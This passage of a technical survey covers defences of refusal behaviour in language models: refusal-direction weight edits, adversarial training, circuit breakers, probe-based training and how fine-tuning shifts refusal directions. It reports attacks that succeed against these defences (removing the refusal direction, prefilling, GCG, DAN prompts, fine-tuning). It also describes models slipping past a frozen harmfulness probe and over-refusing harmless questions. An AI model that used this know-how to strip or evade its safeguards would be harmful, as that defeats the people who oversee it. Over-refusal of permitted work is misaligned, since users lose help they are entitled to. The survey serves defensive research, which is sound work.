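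Each block of a transformer adds to the residual stream through a matrix W, which turns the block's internal numbers z into the addition Wz. Suppose a developer wants to remove the part of that addition that lies along a direction d of length 1. The result is

Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

The bracket on the right is a matrix that the developer can compute once and store in place of W, so the model runs at its normal speed. The developer has to make the same edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the token embedding. Arditi and colleagues proved that editing all these matrices is equivalent to directional ablation, because if no earlier matrix has written anything along d, the only component left to remove is the one the current matrix would add.

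Activation addition is different because it adds the same vector v whatever the input. Glass, Tucker and colleagues note in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) that a weight matrix cannot add such a constant. Any matrix maps zero to zero, so no W' can satisfy W'z = Wz + v for every z. Some layers add a bias term after the multiplication, and this term can include v. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes a steering vector as exactly such a change of bias. Llama models have no bias terms in these places, so a developer would have to add them.

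Reversing the sign of the ablation edit gives W + a·ddᵀW, which amplifies the direction. With a = 0.5, an output's projection onto d rises from 4 to 6, but a projection of 0 stays at 0. Glass and colleagues point out that amplification cannot produce a feature that is absent. This is a drawback for a defender, since a jailbreak may already have pushed the refusal signal close to zero.

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of amplification to individual attention heads and neurons. It computes the cosine between the steering vector and each component's average output, and edits only the components where the cosine's magnitude exceeds a threshold. The edit is proportional to the excess, and it strengthens components whose output points along the vector and weakens those whose output points against it. At equal performance on other tasks, the method scored 17.2% higher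 on safety than the best steering method in the comparison. *WAQS* (2026) derives its edit from a quadratic probe. The resulting shift in activations depends on the input but can still be built into the weights.

### Rank-One Safety Injection

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, proposed Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), which edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

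W' = W + α·s·w̄ᵀ

Here s is the usual difference in means scaled to length 1, α sets the strength, and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. The researchers needed only 50 pairs of prompts and no training.

ROSI is intended to push an average input toward refusal, but its formula does not guarantee this. For an input z, the edit adds α(w̄·z)s, where w̄·z is the average of the entries of Wz. If Wz = (4, 2), the average is 3 and the push is toward refusal, but if Wz = (−4, 2), the average is −1 and the push is away from it. These averages have no obvious connection with harm, so the case for ROSI depends on its test results.

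Those results are good on plain requests. Across nine chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of 550 harmful instructions that got a safe response rose to between 92.7% and 100%. Yi-6B improved the most, from 81.3% to 99.5%. Most of the other models started above 95%, which left little room for improvement. On WildJailbreak, ASR fell from 90.7% to 36.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 42.3% to 8.2% in Gemma 2B, but Qwen2.5-3B still complied with 61.5% of the prompts. Scores on general benchmarks mostly changed by less than a point.

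Compliance with harmless instructions fell most in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 98.6% to 91.4%. These were everyday instructions from Alpaca, so the test probably understates over-refusal.

Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried to restore refusal in four Dolphin models, whose developers had tuned them to ignore safety. These models refuse too rarely to yield a useful direction, so the researchers computed it with a system prompt ordering the models to refuse, then removed the prompt for testing. Safe responses rose from 65.8% to 100% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama version and from 64.4% to 92.0% in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral version. When the researchers computed the direction without the system prompt, the Mistral version's safe responses fell from 64.4% to 47.8%, and two of the other three models also got worse.

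The paper concludes that uncensored models retain a latent safety direction. But the results depended on the system prompt, so the direction may partly represent following an order to refuse. The restored refusals were also easy to bypass. DAN prompts, a family of role-play jailbreaks, still succeeded 44 to 82% of the time, most often against the Llama model that had responded safely to every plain request.

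### Training with the refusal direction removed

If jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, a developer can suppress it during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) first tested whether jailbreaks do work this way on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They ran four attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks) on 400 requests from HarmBench. For the prompts that succeeded, they compared the average activation with and without the attack. In all three models, each attack moved the activations partly opposite to the refusal direction, by much more than chance would explain.

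They then ran the same prompts but reset the component along the refusal direction to its average for the undisguised requests. All four attacks became far less effective. This is weaker causal evidence than it looks, because adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it would probably have blocked an attack that worked in some other way. The shift in activations is better evidence that the attacks have a common effect, though they may have other effects too.

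Their defence, ReFAT, fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. On a random share p of the harmful examples, the training code removes the refusal direction at every layer. The model learns to minimise

L = −p·log P(refusal | request, direction removed) − (1 − p)·log P(refusal | request) − log P(answer | harmless request)

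with each term averaged over its examples. Training changes the direction itself, so the code recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Nothing is removed when the finished model is in use.

The comparison included ordinary refusal training on the same data and three kinds of adversarial training. R2D2 runs GCG during training and trains on the suffixes it finds. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) searches for harmful changes to the token embeddings, and latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for changes to the residual stream. The table gives ASR in percent for Llama-3-8B and the number of passes through the model per training step.

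| Training | GCG | PAIR | Human-written | Refusal direction removed | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 7.1 | 53.3 | – | – |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 7.2 | 50.8 | 1 | 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 6.3 | 43.9 | 2,566 | 6 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 8.0 | 36.5 | 11 | 11 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 6.3 | 45.0 | 11 | 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 1 |

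ReFAT's advantage is clearest against removal of the refusal direction, the attack it trains against. CAT and LAT did slightly better than ReFAT against GCG on this model. ReFAT's gains were larger on the weaker models. It lowered GCG's success rate from 63.5% to 16.6% on Mistral and from 61.4% to 11.6% on Gemma. Compliance with safe XSTest questions barely changed on Llama and Gemma but dropped from 92.4% to 88.4% on Mistral.

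ReFAT saves computation, although Yu and colleagues overstate how much. They report that it uses 1/1,700 as much computation as R2D2, but that ratio counts only forward passes. Counting all passes, ReFAT uses about 1/1,000 as much as R2D2 and about 1/9 as much as CAT or LAT.

GCG and PAIR search for prompts against the model under test, so they adapted to the trained model, but they did not account for how ReFAT works. Some of the GCG prompts that still succeeded led the model to answer in Italian or slang. The researchers suggest computing the direction from more varied instructions.

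### Circuit breakers

In 2024 Andy Zou and colleagues introduced a defence that does not aim for refusal at all. Circuit breakers train the model so that, when it processes harmful text, its activations no longer resemble those it used to have. If h₀ is the original model's activation and h the new one, the loss is

L = c₁·max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + c₂·|h − h₀| on harmless text

The first term falls to zero once h is at right angles to h₀, and the second preserves ordinary behaviour. After training, a model that starts on a harmful answer tends to lapse into gibberish. In the original tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, average attack success fell by nearly 90%, with little loss of general ability. Attackers later jailbroke the released models in stronger evaluations, including some where humans held long conversations with them.

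### DeepRefusal

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these defences with the refusal direction removed and found that most failed. Llama-3-8B with LAT gave harmful answers 91.0% of the time when the direction was recomputed from the defended model, and 87.5% of the time when it came from the original model. With circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers only 1.2% of the time when the recomputed direction was removed, but 48.0% of the time when the original model's direction was removed. A defender who tested only the recomputed direction would have missed this weakness.

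The researchers also tested prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer. Safety training mostly affects those first words, so a model that has begun to comply often continues.

Their own method, DeepRefusal, addresses both weaknesses. Like ReFAT it trains the model to refuse while the refusal direction is missing, but it removes the direction at random places:

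h' = h − Q·M·r(r·h)

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Q is 0 or 1 with equal probability for each layer, and M is chosen the same way for each token, so training removes the direction at about a quarter of layer-token combinations. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to learn to refuse from there. Training on 6,500 examples took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor.

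The table compares attack success rates (ASR), in percent, for the original models, circuit breakers and DeepRefusal. CodeAttack disguises requests as programming tasks, a kind of disguise that DeepRefusal's training data did not cover.

| Model | Training | CodeAttack | GCG | Original model's direction removed | Current model's direction removed | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 87.1 | 24.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 86.8 |
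| | Circuit breakers | 45.7 | 0.0 | 48.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| | DeepRefusal | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 49.0 | 34.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 30.1 |
| | Circuit breakers | 42.1 | 24.0 | 7.9 | 66.0 | 5.4 |
| | DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 86.5 | 82.0 | 94.8 | – | 95.8 |
| | Circuit breakers | 15.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | – | 0.6 |
| | DeepRefusal | 73.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |
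| Gemma 7B | None | 89.6 | 46.0 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 17.5 |
| | Circuit breakers | 9.8 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| | DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(For Mistral, which refuses little to begin with, the "original" direction comes from a version that had been through refusal training.)

DeepRefusal did best overall, with two serious exceptions. CodeAttack succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral, and removing Llama 2's new refusal direction produced harmful answers 36.9% of the time. So training against one direction can leave the model with another refusal direction that an attacker can find and remove. The protection was broader on Llama 3, at least. Xie and colleagues tried attacks using directions built by three other methods, including the independent directions of Wollschläger and colleagues, and none succeeded more than 1.3% of the time.

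DeepRefusal keeps the refusal direction fixed during training, while ReFAT recomputes it. In a test of both options within DeepRefusal, removing Llama 3's current refusal direction gave an attack success rate of 75.8% for the version that recomputed the direction and 0.2% for the fixed version. DeepRefusal reports that the recomputed directions were unstable. But ReFAT reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack to 10.4% on the same model while recomputing its direction, so the cause may be an implementation detail.

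Scores on multiple-choice and maths tests held up well, but conversation quality fell. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, Llama 3 dropped from 6.89 to 5.94 and Mistral from 6.55 to 5.65. The trained models refused between 8.5% and 30.5% of harmless questions chosen to provoke over-refusal. The paper describes this as no significant increase but gives no figure for the original models. There is probably also a copying error in the paper's maths score for Llama 3 with circuit breakers, which is 42.84 compared with 75.44 without them, because the paper prints exactly the same maths and MMLU scores for Mistral with circuit breakers.

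### Training against probes

A probe can also provide the training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a method that lets the model write its own answers, scores each token's activation with a harmfulness probe, and adjusts the model to lower the score. For a probe score z, positive when the token looks harmful, each token contributes

max(0, 1 + z)

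to the loss. A token that scores 2 contributes 3, one that scores −0.5 contributes 0.5, and one at −1 or below contributes nothing. A second term limits how far the model's answers to harmless prompts can move from the original's.

The model may learn to fool the probe while behaving as before. The researchers therefore compared a frozen probe, one that they kept training after every change to the model, and one that they refitted from scratch each time. They used two models that readily comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal direction they had removed. The table shows results for a single linear probe. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the AUROC of a new probe fitted after training.

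| Model | Probe used in training | Plain requests | GCG | Prefilling | AUROC of new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, refusal removed | None | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| | Frozen | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| | Updated | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| | Refitted | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| | Frozen | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
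| | Updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| | Refitted | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

With the frozen probe, the training loss went to zero but the models stayed harmful. Activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together to the safe side of the probe's fixed threshold, so it no longer flagged anything. The two groups were still separable, which is why a new probe worked. The updated and refitted probes turned by up to about 90° as the activations changed, and a simple shift in the activations could not evade them.

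A more complex detector, made of 16 non-linear probes, usually gave lower harmfulness scores when updated. On Llama, the scores were 0.05 for plain requests and 0.07 for each attack. New linear probes fitted after that training had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.87, a drop of at most 0.03.

So a probe could still separate harmful text from harmless text under all three regimes, as long as the defender fitted a new one. But these AUROC figures come from labelled answers in an existing dataset, not from answers the trained models wrote, so they don't show that a probe would catch the harmful answers a trained model still gives.

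The GCG results are also weak evidence. On both untrained models, harmfulness was lower with GCG than without it, presumably because a gibberish suffix mostly spoils the answers of a model that already complies. The prefilling results are more informative. None of the attacks targeted the probe training, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

The resulting models almost never refuse outright. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other responses, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. A user would probably prefer a clear refusal, but these models give an attacker less refusal behaviour to remove. When the researchers applied an automated tool for removing refusal directions, harmfulness changed by between −0.03 and +0.07 in the models trained with updated probes, compared with a rise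 from 0.09 to 0.76 in the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | Hardest tests in the original study | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSI | 50 pairs of prompts, no training | Fixed sets of jailbreaks | Any adaptive attack |
| ReFAT | About 10,000 examples | GCG and PAIR run on the trained model, removal of the direction | Attacks designed around the training |
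| Circuit breakers | Harmful and harmless text, a copy of the original model | Several automated attacks | Later attacks succeeded |
| DeepRefusal | 6,500 examples, one fixed direction | Prefilling, removal of several kinds of direction | Attacks designed around the training, larger models |
| Probe training | Labelled answers, a probe that keeps changing | GCG, prefilling, automated removal of refusal | Attacks aimed at the probes |

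ROSI takes the least effort to try, and its results on plain requests justify testing it on models that refuse too little. For a model whose weights are public, there is stronger evidence for ReFAT and DeepRefusal, because both were tested against attacks that remove the refusal direction. DeepRefusal reports lower attack success rates, but the two papers used different requests and judges, so the rates are not directly comparable. DeepRefusal's failures on Mistral and Llama 2 also show that its results depend heavily on the model.

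Someone with the weights can also fine-tune them, and there is much less evidence about whether the defence survives this. Xie and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks out of their study. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested further training, and the defence failed. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness score of the Llama model trained with the 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training easily overrides the small update that had made the model safe. Inspecting the weights may not reveal such a loss, since Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuning can reverse an edit's effect on behaviour while leaving the edit itself almost intact.

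## How fine-tuning moves the refusal direction

Training on harmless data can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, as happened when Cao and colleagues tuned a Llama model on Alpaca. Refusal depends heavily on a direction in the residual stream, so one plausible explanation is that training rotates this direction or moves harmful prompts away from it. Several teams have measured such changes, and two have designed training methods to limit them. Both methods preserve much of a model's refusal behaviour, but there is weaker evidence that they do so by keeping the direction in place.

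### Three measures of drift

Fine-tuning can rotate the refusal direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measures this by the cosine between the original difference in means and one recomputed at the same layer after training.

Harmful prompts can also activate the old direction less. With a single direction d of length 1, the measure is the projection d·h. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, use several refusal directions at once. They take k perpendicular directions of length 1 as the columns of a matrix B₀ and compute

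projection size = |B₀ᵀh|

This size ignores the sign, so an activation far out on the harmless side would also get a high value.

Fine-tuning can rotate the refusal direction and change how far harmful prompts project onto it, and either change can happen without the other. Suppose the activations for harmful prompts average (4, 2) and those for harmless prompts average (0, 2), so the difference in means is (4, 0). If training subtracts 3 from every first coordinate, the averages become (1, 2) and (−3, 2). The direction stays the same, but the average projection of harmful prompts onto it drops from 4 to 1. If training instead moves only the harmful average, to (4, 5), the difference becomes (4, 3). Its cosine with the old direction is 0.8, but the average projection of harmful prompts onto the old direction is still 4.

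Finally, a model may have a whole subspace of refusal directions, such as the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found, and this subspace can shift. Asif and Amiri extract a new set of directions B_t from the tuned model and compute

subspace drift = 1 − ‖B₀ᵀB_t‖* / k

The nuclear norm ‖·‖* is the sum of the cosines of the principal angles, which describe the tilt between two subspaces. The drift is therefore 1 minus the average cosine. If two subspaces share one direction and their second directions are 60° apart, the cosines are 1 and 0.5, so the drift is 0.25.

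The first and third measures require a new estimate of the direction, and that estimate depends on the prompts used. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) recomputed refusal directions from 64 random resamples of their prompts. The cosines between estimates stayed above 0.9 in most cases, but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in the early and middle layers of their trained Qwen3-8B models. A cosine of 0.75 between an old and a new direction in those layers could therefore be sampling noise.

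### Drift during ordinary fine-tuning

Du and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 reasoning problems with worked solutions and 10,000 examples from Alpaca. They trained the models for ten epochs (passes through the data), then tested them on two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate rose from 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2.

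The refusal direction rotated in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch and little in the last five. In the two Llama models, the drift generally increased with depth. In Qwen2, it was greatest in the middle layers, although the deep layers also drifted strongly. Du and colleagues suggest that the early drift is so sharp because the high initial training loss causes large updates.

Their method, ProCon (short for projection constraint), tries to keep every token at its original position along the original refusal direction. For each token of a training answer, at each layer, it records the projection z₀ onto that direction before training starts. With z as the current projection, it then minimises

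L = L_task + α Σ |z − z₀|

L_task is the ordinary training loss, and the sum runs over all layers and all tokens of the answer. A token whose projection has fallen from 4 to 2.5 at one layer adds 1.5α to the loss. Movement at right angles to the direction adds no penalty.

The weight α sets a trade-off between safety and reasoning. With α at 0.1 or 0.2 throughout training, the models learned the reasoning task as well as they did without the constraint, but safety improved only moderately. Values of 1 or 2 made the models safer but reduced their gain in reasoning. Since the direction drifts most at the start of training, Du and colleagues also tried a warm-up with a strong constraint, followed by the usual ten epochs without one. The Llama models needed about four warm-up epochs. Qwen2 needed about sixteen, which made its training 2.6 times as long.

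Harmless training examples all lie on one side of the refusal direction, so alone they give the constraint little information about the harmful side. Du and colleagues therefore added 1,000 safety-related examples, which also halved the warm-up. The table gives average ASR and accuracy on the reasoning task, in percent.

| Training | Llama 2 ASR | Llama 2 accuracy | Llama 3 ASR | Llama 3 accuracy | Qwen2 ASR | Qwen2 accuracy |
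|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 41.6 | 5.7 | 73.6 | 18.9 | 63.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 66.0 | 71.3 | 76.6 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| Light constraint throughout | 28.8 | 66.2 | 62.7 | 76.4 | 36.3 | 74.8 |
| Warm-up | 20.5 | 66.4 | 37.9 | 77.0 | 33.5 | 75.6 |
| Light constraint and safety examples | 17.0 | 66.8 | 12.5 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 75.8 |
| Warm-up and safety examples | 12.9 | 67.0 | 9.2 | 76.2 | 17.6 | 76.0 |

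ProCon kept nearly all the gain in accuracy, and the full version brought ASR close to its original level. Du and colleagues report results for the safety examples without the constraint only on Llama 2, where ASR was 35.3%, so it is unclear how much the constraint contributed on the other two models. On Llama 3, the light constraint alone reduced ASR little, and most of the improvement came with the safety examples. SWAT, a rival method, shifts early learning onto parts of the model that matter less for safety. With the same examples, its ASR was 11.0% on Llama 3 and 20.9% on Qwen2, only slightly worse than ProCon's.

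ProCon also helped when the training data contained 100 answers that complied with harmful requests. Llama 2's ASR was 67.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on this data, 39.8% with the warm-up, and 15.2% with the warm-up and safety examples. ProCon protects a developer who trains on contaminated data, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the training, because the attacker can leave the constraint out.

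ASR here is only the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase, although harmfulness scores from GPT-4o mostly moved the same way. The evaluation also doesn't test for over-refusal, which Du and colleagues name as a risk of training on too many safety examples.

### Keeping changes out of the refusal subspace

Asif and Amiri tested how little harmful data is needed to damage refusal. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten synthetic harmful examples, using either LoRA or representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes the model's weights and trains small modules that edit its activations as it runs. After tuning with either method, harmful prompts activated the original refusal subspace less, the subspace itself had shifted, and ASR was higher. With LoRA, ASR was between 69% and 75% on three sets of harmful prompts.

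RefusalGuard adds a penalty to ReFT. If h is an activation before the edit and h' the activation after it, the method minimises

L = L_task + λ·|P(h' − h)|², where P = B₀B₀ᵀ

The penalty averages over the edited tokens and sums over the edited layers. Multiplying by P keeps only the part of the edit inside the original refusal subspace. If that subspace were the horizontal axis, the penalty would be 4λ for an edit of (2, 5) and 0.25λ for an edit of (0.5, 5). The model can therefore still learn its task through changes in the other directions.

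Asif and Amiri varied λ on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the table, alignment is the cosine between a harmful prompt's activation and its projection onto the original subspace, and the projection size is relative to its value before training.

| λ | Alignment | Projection size | Subspace drift | ASR (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 7 | – |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 41 | 0.781 |
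| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 27 | 0.779 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 17 | 0.776 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 12 | 0.772 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 9 | 0.764 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.749 |

Without the penalty, the average cosine between the old and new subspaces fell to 0.69, equivalent to a tilt of about 46° in every direction. The tuned model also relied on fewer of the four refusal directions. The most active one accounted for 53% of a harmful prompt's total activation across the four, compared with 31% in the original model and 35% in the model tuned with the penalty.

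The alignment figures are far higher than one would expect from refusal alone. Alignment defined this way is the size of the projection divided by the length of the activation, so a value of 0.91 means that four directions out of 4,096 account for 83% of the activation's squared length. The subspace may include components that most prompts share, in which case the penalty protects more than refusal.

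The drift was greatest at layer 16 of 32 and smaller at layer 24. Du and colleagues found instead that drift in Llama models increased toward the output. The two studies used different training methods and different measures, so there is no general rule yet about which layers a defender should watch.

RefusalGuard kept ASR much lower than LoRA did. Training on the ten harmful examples with RefusalGuard left ASR between 0.9% and 2.0% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 1.3% and 3.0% on Gemma-2-9B. However, models trained with RefusalGuard scored lower on other tasks. Llama solved 67% of GSM8K problems with RefusalGuard and 76% with LoRA. When Asif and Amiri trained Llama on harmless data instead (school maths, medical questions or general instructions), ASR was 33 to 40% with LoRA and 3.5 to 5.5% with RefusalGuard, while accuracy on the trained task was about 2 points lower with RefusalGuard.

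RefusalGuard differs from LoRA both in using ReFT and in having the penalty, so these comparisons can't isolate the penalty's effect. The fairer comparison is between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, where the penalty still cut ASR substantially, from 41% to 12%, and lowered the task score by about one point. But no value of λ in that test brought ASR below 7%, so the results of 2% or less must come from a different set-up or scoring method, which the paper does not explain.

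### Whether drift causes the loss of safety

ProCon and RefusalGuard each reduced both drift and ASR, and in RefusalGuard both fell as λ rose. These results are consistent with drift causing the loss of safety, but also with the possibility that any limit on how far training can move the activations preserves a model's earlier behaviour, including refusal. Applying the same penalty to random directions could distinguish these explanations, but neither paper describes such a control.

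Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, argue that drift does not adequately explain what they observed. They trained two copies of Mistral-7B with the same LoRA budget, number of steps and random seed. One copy had ordinary supervised fine-tuning on general conversations, and the other had R2D2, the adversarial training based on GCG. After 500 steps, the largest principal angle between the original and current top three directions was 53.3° for the ordinary copy and 42.6° for the R2D2 copy. A fixed set of GCG prompts succeeded 57.8% of the time against the ordinary copy and 25.0% of the time against the R2D2 copy.

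The ordinary copy had therefore drifted more and was less robust, which if anything fits the drift explanation. Its earlier results are harder to reconcile with that explanation. Lan and colleagues measured its drift from a checkpoint after only 5 steps, when ASR was already 64.0%. The subspace then turned by 53° while ASR fell slightly. The R2D2 copy's subspace turned by less, but its ASR rose from 0 to 25.0%. The amount of rotation is evidently a poor guide to how much safety a model has gained or lost.

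This comparison does not refute Du and colleagues, because it concerns a different question. Lan and colleagues started from a base model, which has had no safety training, so the ordinary copy had little refusal to lose. They also measured each copy's drift from its own starting checkpoint (step 30 for R2D2) and selected the candidate directions separately, so the two angles are only roughly comparable. They tested only one model, with one seed.

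The 25.0% figure also makes R2D2 look more robust than it is. When the researchers generated new GCG attacks against the model at step 500, ASR was 61.3%. They did not run adaptive attacks on the ordinary copy, so it is unknown how much more robust R2D2 made the model. The R2D2 model's perfect early scores came from refusing everything. Through step 100, it refused all of XSTest's safe questions, and at step 50 it gave no useful answer to any of 60 harmless prompts. By step 500, it refused 22.8% of the safe questions but gave fully helpful answers to only a quarter of the 60 prompts.

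Measuring the angle at only one layer can also miss a shift of the refusal direction to another layer. At each checkpoint, Lan and colleagues looked for the direction that best controlled refusal and could be ablated without much effect on safe prompts. In the R2D2 copy, this direction was at layer 23 or 24 through step 100 and at layer 0 from step 250. The candidate directions still varied along little more than one dimension, so the training had not produced several independent refusal mechanisms.

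In earlier studies, ablating a refusal direction usually raised ASR and reduced refusals. Ablating the layer 0 direction together with its neighbours at step 500 did the opposite, cutting ASR from 25.0% to 0 and raising refusals of XSTest's safe questions from 22.8% to 96.8%. Removing the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the first layer may leave the model unable to tell them apart, so it refuses both.

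The studies better support a fall in projection than a rotation as a cause of lost refusals. Adding or removing the component along the refusal direction changes how often a model refuses, so harmful prompts that activate the direction less should get fewer refusals. A rotation may do no harm if the later layers change with it, and it does not reliably predict whether an old probe still works. A defender who checks a tuned model should therefore measure the signed projection of harmful prompts onto the refusal direction and count actual refusals, even if the direction has rotated only slightly.

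### Different training methods, different refusal

Models trained to refuse from the same starting weights can still compute refusal differently. Nguyen and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 16,000 everyday instructions and 4,000 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. Reasoning-augmented SFT added written reasoning about whether each request was harmful. ORPO trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

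In all three model families, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions was 0.72 to 0.8 in the later layers. In Qwen, the signal separating harmful from harmless prompts was strongest in layers 22 to 30 after SFT or ORPO, but it grew gradually through the whole network after reasoning-augmented SFT.

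The researchers used activation patching to find which parts of each model produced refusals. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's output with its output on a harmless prompt, and measured how far the model's preference moved from refusing to complying. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model behaves as it does on the harmless prompt. A negative value means the replacement made refusal more likely, so the component normally makes refusal less likely.

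The training method and the architecture both affect where refusal happens. In Llama, the largest effect after SFT came from one attention head in layer 30, at −0.33. After training with reasoning, it came from the feed-forward block in layer 31, at +0.90, and after ORPO the effect was spread across several feed-forward blocks. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks mattered most after all three kinds of training. Gemma's components had similar effects of +0.24 to +0.47 after SFT and ORPO, but uneven effects after training with reasoning.

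The methods also led to different behaviour. The table shows, in percent, each model's ASR on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT (a set of harmful requests in seven forms) and the share of XSTest prompts it wrongly refused.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
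| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the internal differences to the training objective, but they did not fully control the comparison. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they trained it on a separate set of 11,179 BeaverTails prompts, which may partly explain its low ASR. Training with reasoning also made Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before answering, so at the end of the prompt they were about to start reasoning, not to refuse. A direction read there would differ for that reason alone. This cannot be the full explanation, because Llama's direction also differed,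 even though Llama often refused plainly harmful requests without written reasoning.

A defender who steers may need to choose different layers for different training methods. In Gemma trained with reasoning, adding the refusal direction at layers 22 to 26, where the gap between harmful and harmless prompts was large, cut ASR on WildJailbreak from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it at later layers, where patching had the most effect, cut ASR only from 38.0% to 32.8%. In Qwen after SFT, steering at the layers with the widest gap cut ASR from 32.8% to 5.6% but also halved accuracy on MMLU. Each figure comes from a single run and would probably vary somewhat if repeated. Between two runs of the same ORPO-trained Gemma on 256 harmless prompts, 18 answers switched from refusal to compliance.

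### Existing features that activate on different prompts

When training rotates the refusal direction, it may have created a new representation of refusal, or the model may now build refusal from other features it already had. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in *Feature Drift*. They trained sparse autoencoders, each with 65,536 features, on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, then used the autoencoders to reconstruct the activations of the corresponding chat models.

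The reconstructions were only about 7 to 8% worse, and most of that loss came from the switch to chat data, not from the chat model's weights. The old dictionary could therefore still describe the chat model, even though some activations had changed. On 13 to 17% of tokens, the cosine between the base and chat activations was below 0.9, and on those tokens only 10 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

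Galichin and colleagues studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B at layer 15. They computed the chat model's refusal direction as a difference in means, then tried to rebuild it from the 64 autoencoder features that responded most to harmful prompts. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the original when they chose features by their activity in the chat model, and 0.34 when they used activity in the base model. Only 5 features appeared in both sets.

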